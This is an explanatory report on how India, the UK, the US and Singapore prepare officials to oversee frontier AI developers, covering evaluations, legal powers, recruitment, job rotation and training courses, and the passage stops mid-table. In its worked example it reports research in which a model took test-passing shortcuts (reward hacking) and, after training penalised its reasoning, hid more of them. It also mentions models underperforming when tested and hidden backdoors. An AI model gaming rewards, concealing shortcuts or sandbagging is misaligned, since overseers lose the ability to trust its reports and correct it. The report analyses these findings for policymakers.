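# How governments train officials to oversee frontier AI: India, the United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore

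## What officials must judge, and who decides in the four countries

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them American, make these models, and a single model may write software, answer medical questions and search a bank's network for security flaws. Governments have begun to oversee these companies by asking for early access to models, running tests, writing rules and investigating when something goes wrong. Few of the people who sign off this work trained as computer scientists. In India, the United Kingdom and Singapore, most are generalists, recruited for broad ability and moved between policy fields. The United States relies more on specialists, hired by an agency for one post, and puts political appointees above them. All these officials need technical judgement, the ability to tell what a technical claim does and does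 not show and when to ask for more evidence.

No one has settled exactly which models count as frontier AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines it by capability alone. The paper sets no threshold for model size or training compute, and it includes AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. This definition suits a survey, since what counts as frontier keeps changing, but it is less useful to an official drafting a rule, because a company has to know whether the rule covers its next model.

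### How anyone knows what a model can do

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. For example, a tester might give a model fifty programs with known security flaws and count how many it breaks into. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes the work needed to interpret the score. A model's score depends on the tools and instructions that testers give it, so they have to experiment to find the setup that produces its best performance. Then they read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it reached an answer by trying every possibility, or failed because the question was faulty. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers gave up too early, or that the model detected the test and performed below its ability.

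Developers report a model's abilities, risks and test results in a system card, though some give the document another title. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than ninety pages. It has chapters on chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, cyberattacks, manipulation, and loss of control, meaning a model that acts outside its makers' supervision. It also has sections on testing by outside bodies and on deliberate underperformance. Officials who read such a document should remember that the company chose and ran most of the tests and drafted the conclusions.

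US officials overseeing AI models mostly start from what the manufacturer tells them, according to Garance Burke of the Associated Press in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). For cars, by contrast, the government runs its own crash tests, shares the data with the public and sets national standards.

### Five decisions

Officials who oversee frontier AI decide whether to restrict or permit a release, whether to accept a company's safety claim, which tests to commission, how to write a rule, and how to respond to an incident.

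A government can restrict a release without banning it, by asking for a delay, a launch to vetted customers only, or stronger safeguards. The choice is hardest with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. IFP thinks US policymakers should be able to say, among other things, how capable an open-weight model has to be before it poses an unacceptable biological risk. An official can't settle that from a test score alone. A model that answers exam questions about viruses may still be little help to a novice in a laboratory, so the official has to know which of these abilities the test measured.

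Officials must judge safety claims such as Google's finding, for Gemini 4 Argon, of no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. This finding matters because AI that sped up its own development would leave governments less time to react. Before relying on it, an official would want to know how Google measured acceleration, what baseline it used and whether anyone outside the company saw the data. Those answers are hard to get. According to IFP, companies keep much of what they know about frontier capabilities secret from one another, and the briefings that reach policymakers are infrequent, high-level and sanitised.

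Officials who commission tests must decide which ones to leave to others. IFP argues that companies already test general ability well, and that government staff should concentrate on national security, such as whether a model gives real help with biological weapons or whether a foreign model contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off. Nobody yet has a dependable method for finding backdoors, so officials who commission a search should expect to learn only that it found none, which does not prove that the model has none.

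Anyone writing a rule for AI has to describe in fixed words a technology that will have changed before the rule takes effect. The European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, is a well-documented example. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act relies on assumptions that do not hold for agents: that a system's boundaries can be set when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides cleanly between the firms that build it and the firms that deploy it. They also find that the Act's performance measures (accuracy, consistency and robustness) suit agents poorly. They conclude that governing agents takes deep technical expertise that governments struggle to supply. Better-trained drafters probably would not have foreseen agents in 2021, but they might have noticed how much the text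 depended on AI systems staying the same.

Officials have the least time to judge incidents. Qiao and colleagues define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, damage to critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. They assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public information up to August 2026. Most did relatively well on institutions and worse on technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, so officials in most of these countries lack a settled way to learn that something has gone wrong.

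The 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, illustrates what officials have to judge after an incident. A class action seeks to hold OpenAI liable for the hack, and the plaintiffs argue that the incident's autonomous nature is no defence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, also relays a New York Times report that staff concerns about the security of OpenAI's models had gone unheeded months earlier. Officials therefore need to ask who had warned of the breach and what the company did with the warning, as well as how the breach worked.

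### A worked example: 61% fewer of what?

Developers train models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, and a model can sometimes earn the reward without doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes certain tests may write code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking. Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch shortcuts.

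*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also fell by accident on the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts dropped by 61%. That figure counts only the shortcuts the model discussed openly, so a generalist official who sees it in a briefing could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model now cheats 61% less.

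Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the fuller passage from Google's safety report. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Over the same training run, features of solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training and the 26% is a rise in that number. This simplifies what Google did, which was to measure features of solutions, not count shortcuts.

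| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On these assumptions, the model cheated more than before, and the cheating that a reader of its reasoning would miss roughly quadrupled. Even the shortcuts it still mentioned fell by only about a tenth. The 61% figure counts words, which a model can stop using much faster than it changes its conduct.

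An official can expose the mistake by asking, "61% fewer of what, and how did you count the shortcuts that the model never mentioned?" This requires no mathematics beyond percentages, but it does require knowing that written reasoning is evidence about a model's behaviour, and that training can change the evidence while leaving the behaviour the same or making it worse. Many generalists have seen the same problem elsewhere. For example, if a hospital punishes nurses for reporting errors, reports of errors fall. An official who spent three years in a health ministry may think of this question sooner than a programmer would, if somebody has explained what the written reasoning is for.

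A careful official would also ask whether the penalty caused the change and how widely the result applies. In a similar Google run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. But the run with the penalty was small and not part of any production model, so it would also be wrong to tell the minister that Gemini 4 Argon hides its cheating. Google published both figures and cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Officials will find such results harder to judge when a company reports only the favourable figure.

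### Using AI, buying AI and overseeing its makers

Governments that speak of training officials "in AI" may mean any of three things, and the skills overlap less than the shared name suggests.

Officials who use AI tools need AI literacy, a basic knowledge of what the tools do and how to use them responsibly at work. For example, an official who uses a chatbot to summarise 2,000 replies to a public consultation should know that the summary may contain made-up quotations, and which documents they must never upload.

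Buying AI systems for government takes procurement skills. The official writes down what the department needs, tests the product on the department's own cases, and negotiates over data, price and exit terms. The department has a strong bargaining position because it can decline to buy if the trial goes badly.

Overseeing the companies that build frontier models differs from both. The government may not be a customer, and refusing to buy a model does not reduce the risk that someone else will misuse it. Testing a model on a department's own paperwork will not show whether it could help an attacker shut down a power grid. Officials depend on evidence that comes mostly from the company they oversee, about behaviour that may be rare and may appear only under unusual conditions.

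Daily use of AI tools teaches overseers useful things, for example that a model can be excellent at one task and hopeless at a similar one. But it can also mislead them, because a year of good results from a chatbot shows mostly typical behaviour, which is weak evidence of how a model acts when it is under attack or has a reason to cheat. The number of officials trained in AI is therefore a poor measure of a government's capacity for oversight unless one also knows what they learned.

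Even specialists blur the line between overseeing AI developers and using AI in government. Qiao and colleagues' list of what countries have done to govern frontier AI includes, for the United States, federal memoranda on the responsibilities of agencies. The memorandum they cite concerns speeding up the federal government's own use of AI. It may help agencies use AI better, but it gives nobody authority over developers.

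### Four civil services

In India, Indian Administrative Service officers fill most senior posts in central ministries and state governments. The Union Public Service Commission selects these officers through a national examination, and the central government assigns each to a state. They then move between district administration, state departments and ministries in Delhi, often after only a year or two in a post. An officer may come to technology policy after running a district and leave it for health or agriculture. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which leads on AI, employs engineers and scientists, but its top jobs usually go to generalists.

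British civil servants are politically impartial and keep their jobs when ministers change. Departments advertise posts and officials choose which to apply for, so people build careers by moving from subject to subject. Economists, statisticians and scientists have professional tracks, while the policy officials who draft advice to ministers are mostly generalists. In 1968 a government committee chaired by Lord Fulton complained that the service relied too heavily on generalists. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is responsible for AI.

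Singapore draws most of its top officials from a small corps, the Administrative Service. The Public Service Commission awards many of them university scholarships when they leave school. The Public Service Division, the government's central personnel office, later rotates them between ministries and statutory boards, which are agencies with their own staff and budgets. Specialists tend to work in the boards. The main board for AI is the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), under the Ministry of Digital Development and Information.

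American agencies hire for a particular post with a set description and grade, so an expert can join mid-career and spend decades in one field. Roughly 4,000 political appointees sit above the career staff. They change with the president and sometimes more often, so leadership can be unstable. ABC News reports that the US government institute that tests AI models got a new director in April 2026, who left within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has also served as acting director since then. Unlike a British or Indian ministry, where the permanent official may know too little about AI, an American agency may have an expert but no leader who stays long enough to act on the expert's advice.

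### What the law lets them do

None of the four governments licenses frontier models, so no official can stop a release by refusing a permit. Most of what officials can do depends on the companies' agreement or on older laws written for other purposes.

The United States has the most influence, because the leading Western developers are American companies, but its federal government has chosen to hold few formal powers over them. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House, promising internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding". Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that Congress remains deadlocked over legislation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports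 that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

Federal testing is voluntary too. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency sets a classified threshold for cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it, and the government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' early access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one office both writes the standard and applies it, so no outside party with technical expertise can catch a mistake. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not released it in September, so outsiders could not inspect the method either.

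The testing institute is part of the Commerce Department and works with companies by agreement. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); until recently it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well. In the same ABC News story, critics worry that the institute may now soften its findings to suit the industry, while others expect the move to bring it more attention and perhaps more money.

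Binding duties in the United States come mainly from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office.

In Britain, the UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has published research on more than 30 frontier systems, according to Qiao and colleagues, but no statute lets it demand access to a model or block its release. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament has not yet passed them. Other authorities have powers in related areas. Ofcom regulates online safety, the Information Commissioner regulates the use of personal data, and ministers can block the takeover of an AI company on national security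 grounds. A British official who concluded that a model was too dangerous to release would have to persuade the company not to release it.

Singapore's ministry and IMDA have worked mostly through voluntary guidance and testing schemes, including a sandbox for evaluating generative AI that Qiao and colleagues mention. The state's compulsory powers cover particular harms. The Commissioner of Cybersecurity can investigate cyber incidents and give directions to the owners of critical systems, and under the Online Criminal Harms Act the government can order online services to block content connected with crime. These laws let officials act quickly against a harmful use of AI but give them little power over the release of a model.

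India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology can draw on the Information Technology Act of 2000, which lets the central government block online content on grounds such as national security and public order. In March 2024 the ministry tried to go further with an advisory telling platforms to get government permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indian users. The advisory didn't specify how much testing was enough. Start-ups and lawyers objected, and about two weeks later the ministry replaced it with one that dropped the permission requirement. In its governance guidelines of November 2025, the ministry took the view that existing law is enough for now. India is stricter about incidents. Since 2022 the national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, has required companies to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours, so an Indian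 official may have to interpret a technical account before the company has worked out what happened.

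## Entry exams, specialist recruitment and job rotation

Who reads such an account, and how well, depends on entry rules much older than AI. *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service* (Romeo, 2026) traces the British rules to Northcote and Trevelyan's 1854 report. They wanted government to recruit by examination, promote on merit and make first appointments on uniform terms. Romeo, who heads the British civil service, credits the uniform terms with establishing the generalist official. India and Singapore inherited the generalist idea under British rule. American reformers borrowed the competitive examination in 1883 but tied it to particular jobs.

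### What the entrance tests measure

India's Union Public Service Commission runs the Civil Services Examination every year. The exam starts with two multiple-choice papers. Marks in the first, on general studies, decide who goes on. The second tests comprehension, logical reasoning, data interpretation and numeracy at the level of a sixteen-year-old's schoolwork, and candidates need only a third of the marks to pass. Those who go on write nine papers: two language papers that they only have to pass, an essay, four general studies papers and two papers on a subject of their choice. The last stage is an interview.

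The chosen subject carries 500 of the 2,025 marks that count. Candidates can choose statistics or electrical engineering, but also history or Tamil literature, and many engineers pick a humanities subject. The general studies papers cover science and technology, including computers and robotics, mostly at the level of general awareness. Someone can therefore join the Indian Administrative Service (IAS) without having analysed data since school. In 2025 the commission told the Supreme Court that it would publish provisional answers soon after the first stage of the exam, which helps candidates challenge faulty questions but does not change the syllabus.

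The Fast Stream is Britain's main graduate programme for future civil service leaders. *Civil service fast stream*, an explainer by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, describes the process for 2026 entry. Applicants took two online tests, one on workplace scenarios and one based on a case study. Those who passed took a half-day online assessment with a written advice exercise, a stakeholder exercise and a conversation about their own development. Most schemes add a final board at which the relevant profession sets its own tests, but the policy, human resources and digital schemes don't, so a future AI policy adviser can join without facing a technical examiner. In the 2024–25 round, 72,691 people applied and 754 succeeded, of whom 217 joined the policy scheme, 58 the digital scheme and 12 the cyber security scheme.

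Civil Service World's *Civil service recruitment* (2026) reports that the British government will replace Success Profiles, its hiring framework since 2018, with a model meant to "emphasise skills and expertise", and has announced a rapid review of the Fast Stream. The review needs to settle whether the scheme wants future senior civil servants or people who are very good at a specialism, a question a participant raises in the Institute for Government's *Tackling the challenges faced by the fast stream*. The think tank also found very little public evidence that earlier reforms had made the scheme more effective.

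Of the four countries, Singapore selects future officials earliest, at about eighteen. Its Public Service Commission looks at school results and activities, gives applicants psychometric tests and interviews the best. Scholarship winners study in Singapore or abroad at public expense and must then work for the government for several years. Some study engineering or computer science, but the commission doesn't require technical training. Outsiders can't easily tell how much quantitative reasoning counts, because the commission doesn't publish its scoring. Officers can enter the Administrative Service later, once they have done well in early postings.

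American agencies assess applicants for specific jobs. For example, a federal computer scientist generally needs about ten university courses in mathematics, statistics and computing, including calculus. Policy posts require much less. For years agencies screened many applicants with questionnaires on which they rated their own expertise, a method that favours confident applicants. The Chance to Compete Act of December 2024 pushes agencies towards real tests of skill, and the Merit Hiring Plan of May 2025 directs them to use at least one technical or similar assessment. As first issued, the plan also called for most applicants to write a short essay on how they would advance the president's priorities. Political appointees, who often make the final decision, take no test.

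General exams do find able people. In a 2016 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Vaishnav and Khosla concluded that exam scores and education strongly predict how well IAS officers do early in their careers. That is a reason to keep a hard exam, but it doesn't show that high scorers can judge a technical claim. In *Reforming the Indian Administrative Service* (2023), Mayaram, a former Indian finance secretary, proposes a separate IAS exam that tests for an analytical mind. He also proposes promoting officers to secretary, the top post in a ministry, at around 50, so that each could serve two terms of five years.

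An exam can test technical judgement without testing programming. Examiners could give candidates Google's 61% figure and ask what else they would need to know before briefing a minister. But exam reform is too slow to help a government that needs better judgement of the models coming out next month. An IAS officer comes up for review for senior posts in Delhi about twenty years after joining, so a better exam in 2027 would improve decisions at that level from about 2047. Even Fast Streamers, who rise sooner, take around three years to reach a middle-management grade.

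### Hiring specialists

Governments can get expertise more quickly by hiring people who already know the subject. India has done this since 2018 through lateral entry, the recruitment of outsiders directly into middle or senior government posts. They join as joint secretaries, directors or deputy secretaries, usually for three years with a possible extension to five, so lateral entry does not create a permanent corps of specialists.

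In August 2024 the Union Public Service Commission advertised 45 lateral-entry posts, including one for emerging technologies in the electronics ministry. Three days later the government asked it to withdraw the advertisement, after opposition parties and some of the government's own allies objected to the lack of caste quotas. India reserves a share of government jobs for historically disadvantaged groups, but the government had treated each lateral post as a single vacancy, to which no quota applies. The personnel minister, Jitendra Singh, wrote that lateral entry had to serve the constitution's aim of social justice.

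Two years later Singh addressed a 15-day refresher course for lateral entrants. According to Prokerala's *AI, digital tools reshape governance; civil servants need continuous learning* (2026), the curriculum included policy analysis, municipal finance, public health and cybersecurity. Singh spoke of emerging technologies mainly as a means of delivering government programmes, so the course was closer to AI literacy training than to training in the oversight of developers. He also said that about 63 officers had entered by this route so far, the same number the government gave in July 2024, which suggests that lateral recruitment has not resumed since the withdrawal.

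Britain can appoint outsiders permanently but mostly promotes from within. The Senior Salaries Review Body (2026), an independent panel that advises on top officials' pay, reports that 845 people entered the senior civil service in 2024–25. About 79% were promoted internally and 11% came from the private sector. The panel found that government still struggled to recruit senior digital staff, 8.8% of whom resigned that year, compared with 3.7% of all senior civil servants. Outsiders can negotiate their pay but officials being promoted can't, so some officials leave and come back at a higher salary, which the panel calls "pay tourism".

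The think tank Re:State proposes a scheme with higher starting pay of £90,000 that would lead to a deputy director's post after two years, according to Civil Service World's *Think tank sets out vision for new 'Mid-Career Fast Stream'* (2026). The scheme would shorten the wait for a senior post, but £90,000 is far below what a frontier AI company pays an experienced researcher. Governments have also tried exceptions, such as fixed terms in the US Tech Force and special pay rules at the UK AI Security Institute.

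Specialists who stay in government need a career that doesn't force them to become generalists. Britain's government scientists and engineers have a profession of around 10,000 people and their own Fast Stream, though it still moves recruits between departments over three years, according to Government Science and Engineering's *Applications are now open for Science and Engineering Fast Stream 2026* (2025). Singapore's Smart Nation Scholarship pays for technology degrees and leads to specialist work at IMDA, the Government Technology Agency or the Cyber Security Agency. Engineers in these agencies can advance without joining the Administrative Service, but the ministry's generalists usually make the policy, so engineers' knowledge informs it only if the generalists ask for their advice.

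Most technologists in government build or buy services. An engineer who has spent ten years working on passport renewals knows a lot about software but may never have read a system card.

### How rotation erodes what officials learn

An official who has followed one AI developer for two years might remember which of its safety claims held up, which tests it quietly dropped, and which of its scientists give straight answers. When she moves to another job, the files she leaves her successor would contain little of this.

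Lord Freud, a British welfare minister for more than six years, described watching the "third, fourth, fifth generation" of officials come through one area, according to the Institute for Government's *The government is right to want to reduce civil service turnover*. The think tank's 2019 report, *Moving on*, found that the Treasury's welfare team and the housing ministry's homelessness team had changed almost entirely in three years. The think tank estimated that excess turnover cost up to £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity, and thought the indirect costs were higher. It blamed an open internal job market and a cap on pay that meant people needed a new job to get a rise.

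Indian officials change posts more often. In *Traveling Agents*, Iyer and Mani (2012) followed the careers of 2,800 Indian Administrative Service officers from 1980 to 2004. An officer had a 53% chance of being transferred each year, and the average posting lasted 16 months, although official bodies had recommended three to five years. Some transfers were between similar jobs, so officers could sometimes use what they had learned in their previous post.

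If a generalist needs six months to learn enough about frontier AI to question a company's claims, a two-year posting leaves 18 months of informed work.

| Posting | Length in months | Left after learning | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical Fast Stream posting | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Average IAS posting, 1980–2004 | 16 | 10 | 63% |
| Two-year posting | 24 | 18 | 75% |
| Term that Mayaram proposes for secretaries | 60 | 54 | 90% |

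The six months for learning is a guess, and officials are of some use while they learn. But they also lose time at the end of a posting, when they apply for the next job and hand over the current one. If that takes two months, the 18 months left after learning fall to 16. The table also understates the effect on teams. If an official and her manager both serve two years, and their start dates are unrelated, at least one of them is still learning about 44% of the time.

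Two years may no longer be typical for senior British officials. The Senior Salaries Review Body gives a median of 2.7 years in the current role for 2024–25, up from 1.9 years in 2021–22. These figures measure how long people have been in post so far, so completed postings will mostly be longer. The Institute for Government initially confused the two measures in *Moving on*, writing that senior officials stayed in post for less than two years, then corrected this to say that they had been in post for less than two years.

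About 18% of senior officials left or changed roles in 2024–25. At that rate, the average stay would be more than five years. However, departments record internal moves unevenly, and the review body warns that the true rate could be significantly higher. The 18% is also an average across all professions. The Institute for Government's *Staff turnover in the civil service* found that small policy departments lose staff faster than big operational ones, and AI policy is handled by small policy departments.

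The Institute for Government calculates that turnover across the whole civil service fell from 12.7% in 2023–24 to 8.9% in 2024–25, mainly because fewer people switched departments. The think tank warns that this doesn't mean the problem is solved, since recruitment freezes may have left officials with fewer jobs to move to, and nobody outside government can see how many changed jobs within a department. Markson (2026), in *Civil Service Statistics*, reports a lower figure of 6.9% for 2025–26, alongside a count of people who left the service altogether. The 6.9% seems to exclude moves between departments, and if so it isn't comparable with the 8.9%.

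Higher pay is the most obvious way to keep officials in their posts. Britain's digital profession already lets strong performers earn more each year in the same job. The government will now spend 1% of the senior pay bill on rises within a role, according to Government Business' *Performance-related pay for senior civil servants*. These rises reward exceptional performance, so an official who knows the subject well but is only competent may still have to change jobs to earn more. Britain has also set a minimum time that senior officials are expected to stay in a post, but it is not contractual.

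### What the research on Indian officials found

IAS officers have little say over their postings, which makes it easier to study how a career path affects promotion. In most jobs, ambitious people choose their own path, so its effects are hard to separate from those of their personal qualities. Ferguson and Hasan (2013), in *Specialization and Career Dynamics*, used records of more than 4,000 officers from 1974 to 2008 to study whether specialists or generalists got promoted. Specialists did better throughout their careers.

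The reasons for promoting specialised officers changed over time. Early on, they won promotion even to jobs outside their field, which suggests that superiors read a focused record as a sign of general ability. If someone moves around a lot, Ferguson told Eule (2013) for a Stanford business school article on the study, "you can't tell if they're good at everything or bad at everything." Later, promotions matched the skills officers had built up.

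The study is good evidence about careers, but promotion doesn't show that an officer makes good decisions. The postings also weren't random. Iyer and Mani found that a new chief minister, the elected head of a state government, raised an officer's chance of transfer that year by about five percentage points. The increase was 2.2 points smaller for officers who had ranked in the top twenty of their intake. Able officers therefore had steadier careers, so some of the apparent reward for specialising may be a reward for ability.

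Iyer and Mani's findings also bear on whether officers will choose to learn a hard subject. Highly ranked officers spent more time in training abroad, and selection panels were about 14 percentage points more likely to approve them for senior posts in Delhi. But over a whole career, their jobs were no more important on average than other officers' jobs. In the state of Uttar Pradesh, officers whose caste matched the chief minister's political base were nearly seven percentage points more likely to hold an important post. Iyer and Mani conclude that expertise and loyalty are alternative routes to success. An ambitious officer may therefore reasonably decide that a year spent on model evaluations would do too little for their career to be worthwhile.

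The evidence that transfers harm results is fairly weak. Districts with more politically driven transfers did no worse at immunising children or finishing roads. Poverty fell somewhat less in these districts between 1987 and 1999. A 10-percentage-point higher chance of a politically driven transfer was associated with a fall in poverty that was 0.9 percentage points smaller. This link is only suggestive, because something else may have driven both. Rotation may well do more damage to a small team working on frontier AI, because a district has many permanent staff who know how to run a vaccination drive, while the team has far less experience to draw on when someone leaves. None of these studies measured the effect on such teams.

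### The case for generalists

Few decisions about frontier AI are purely technical. Suppose a company plans to publish the weights of a model that is very good at biology. The security services want a delay, medical researchers want access, and the trade ministry worries about offending the US government. A virologist can say how much the model would help an attacker, but an official has to weigh that against the other concerns and write advice that a minister can defend in Parliament. An official who has worked with two of those three groups knows whom to call in each and what each can give up.

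Generalists are also less susceptible to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the interests of those it regulates. Frontier AI is prone to capture because the few companies that make the models also employ most of the people who understand them. A specialist in government may expect to work for one of these companies next and be reluctant to antagonise it, while a generalist whose next job is in hospitals has less to gain from pleasing it. Rotation also brings in newcomers, who may question claims that everyone else in the department has stopped questioning.

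Technical knowledge also ages quickly. An engineer who mastered image recognition in 2016 had much to relearn by 2026, while the habit of asking how a figure was counted has remained useful. Varied and difficult work seems to build this kind of general ability. Chattopadhyay and Choudhury, in *Sink or Swim*, studied IAS officers whose first postings were nearly random and found that those sent to more challenging places advanced faster in the short term. Private employers sometimes prefer breadth too. Merluzzi and Phillips (2016), in *The Specialist Discount*, found that business graduates focused on investment banking were less than half as likely to get several job offers as comparable classmates with mixed records. This finding is more relevant to hiring in banking than to officials, but it shows that specialising isn't always an advantage.

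These are strong arguments for having generalists near the top, but much weaker ones for moving them every 16 months. Someone who spends five years in each post can still work in five or six fields over a career, which is plenty for coordination and breadth.

Independence is harder to protect when officials stay longer, because they have more time to grow close to a few companies. A government could keep an official in AI but change the companies she deals with halfway through, and limit which jobs she may take when she leaves. Very long stays can also make officials unproductive, which the Institute for Government describes as a problem in the British civil service outside London, in contrast to the short stays in Whitehall.

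## Courses and training academies for serving officials

Governments can train serving officials much faster than they can change an entry exam or lengthen postings. All four countries now offer AI courses, and some are open to every public employee. Most teach officials to use AI at work, and a few cover buying it. Hardly any cover the companies that make frontier models.

### Courses for everyone

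India has the largest programme. In 2020 the government launched Mission Karmayogi, which aims to replace occasional training with continuous online learning. Its platform, iGOT Karmayogi, had more than 17 million registered government employees by July 2026 and offered 218 courses on AI and emerging technology, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Prioritising AI, Digital Skills Training for Civil Servants* (2026).

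That total is weak evidence about the officials who decide on AI. The Indian Administrative Service has about 5,500 officers, so even if all of them had registered, they would be only one user in 3,000. Completions are a slightly better measure than registrations. The Capacity Building Commission's *Global Digital Capacity Building Alliance* (2026) counts more than 70 million completed courses among 15 million users in January 2026, or between four and five per user. But these cover every subject on the platform, from leadership to data protection law, and a completion shows only that someone reached the end of a course.

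An online platform suits a service whose officers change jobs often. The commission, which oversees the mission, describes an AI tool that compares an officer's record with the skills the role needs, then recommends courses. An officer who moves from a district to the electronics ministry could start learning about AI in the first week. But the tool can recommend only courses in the catalogue, so it will help officers learn to oversee AI only if somebody writes a course on that.

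In October 2025 Singapore introduced a basic AI literacy course that every public officer must take. In Ethos' *Foreword* (2025), the head of the civil service, Leo Yip, says the government wants every officer to use digital, data and AI tools in daily work. He also asks officers to spend at least an hour a week learning something new or trying an AI tool.

Singapore's new Institute of Digital Government is meant to train more than 150,000 officers. The digital ministry sets its priorities and standards, and the Civil Service College, the country's main training academy, designs and delivers the teaching. In *Speech by Minister Chan Chun Sing at Public Service Festival*, Chan (2026), the minister in charge of the public service, gave September 2026 as the starting date. He described AI as "but a tool" and cited the state pension board, which saves 20,000 hours a year by using AI to transcribe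 and summarise calls.

Singapore's permanent secretaries and other senior leaders have also taken digital courses since 2024, including some on AI, according to Yip. Voluntary courses tend to attract people already interested in the subject, while busy or sceptical permanent secretaries can skip them. If Singapore wanted to teach its most senior officials how to question an AI developer, it would already have a way to get them to attend.

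Britain has relied more on campaigns. Through One Big Thing, the Cabinet Office picks one subject each year for the whole civil service to learn about. It chose AI in 2025 and again in 2026, when the theme was "AI in Action". In April 2026 the government's digital profession launched a new curriculum that describes each course more clearly and helps officials find the right level.

The National School of Government and Public Services opened in October 2026 with a residential campus outside York. Ministers had closed an earlier National School in 2012. The Cabinet Office's *Minister launches new campus for National School of Government* (2026) describes AI training in subjects from cutting clerical work to cloud engineering, and presents it as a way to make the public sector more productive. The School promises on its website to evaluate its teaching "for real impact". It also runs the College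 for National Security, which would be a suitable place for a course on the misuse of frontier models.

Of the four countries, only the United States has a law on AI training for officials. Congress passed the Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act, known as the AI Training Act, in 2022. It requires the White House budget office to teach officials who buy, plan and manage federal systems how AI works, how it can help government, what risks it carries and how to reduce them. The office must update the training at least every two years until the requirement lapses in 2032. The Act doesn't require training for officials who scrutinise AI developers but have no part in buying or managing systems.

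The General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that handles much of the government's buying, ran the courses. The CIO Council's *AI training* describes sessions GSA held with Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The sessions introduced types of algorithm, the technical basis of foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks), examples of harm, and techniques developers use to reduce risk. GSA's *Empowering responsible AI* (2024) reports that more than 14,000 people from nearly 200 government organisations registered for the 2024 series, which ran from September to October. Average satisfaction was 92%, though this does not measure what participants learned.

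The American programme looks smaller now. In October 2026, GSA's *Events and training* listed one upcoming event, a hackathon on connecting AI agents to government systems, and officials had to sign in to see recordings of past sessions. Officials can still take the 2024 sessions as online modules, but these predate most of what AI agents can now do. GSA also runs separate courses. *Mastering Agentic AI Systems*, an advanced course of nine weekly one-hour sessions taught by a GSA employee, began in July 2026. For *Software Assurance and Securing AI* (2026), a one-off session in August, GSA brought in the National Institute of Standards and Technology to explain how attackers exploit AI systems.

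Graham (2026) reports in *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* that the Defense Department is creating compulsory AI training that the head of its security academy calls "very basic".

Mass courses have advantages, even for oversight. When governments rotate generalists, they cannot know who will be advising on AI in two years, so it helps if everyone starts with the same vocabulary. Incidents may also come to light outside the AI ministry. For example, a hospital manager who knows that a model can fail in unexpected ways is more likely to report strange behaviour than to blame the network.

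But these courses use a lot of working time. A one-hour course for 150,000 officers takes about nine times as many hours as a full-time, week-long course for 400 officials. They may also give both ministers and officials false confidence. A minister who can tell parliament that 17 million employees have joined a learning platform has less reason to ask whether forty people in the ministry can interpret a system card.

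### Sorting the syllabuses

Titles are a poor guide to what a course covers. A course on "AI governance", for example, may cover a department's rules for its own chatbots or a government's rules for AI developers. The table below takes a published syllabus from each country and sorts its contents by whether they concern using AI, buying it or overseeing its developers. Building a system inside government counts as using AI.

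India's *Empowering Public Sector Leadership* (2025), from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, is the most detailed document. This competency framework lists what officials at each level should know and be able to do, including nine practical or "functional" competencies. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Launch of Institute of Digital Government (Factsheet)* (2026) gives the best outline of Singapore's training. In the United Kingdom, the Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) learning and development* lists the main courses for government analysts, many of which are open to all civil servants. *GSA AI Training Series Content* (2026) summarises the three tracks of the US General Services Administration's 2024 series.

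| Country and document | Items | Using AI | Buying AI | Overseeing its makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India: functional competencies | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1, in part |
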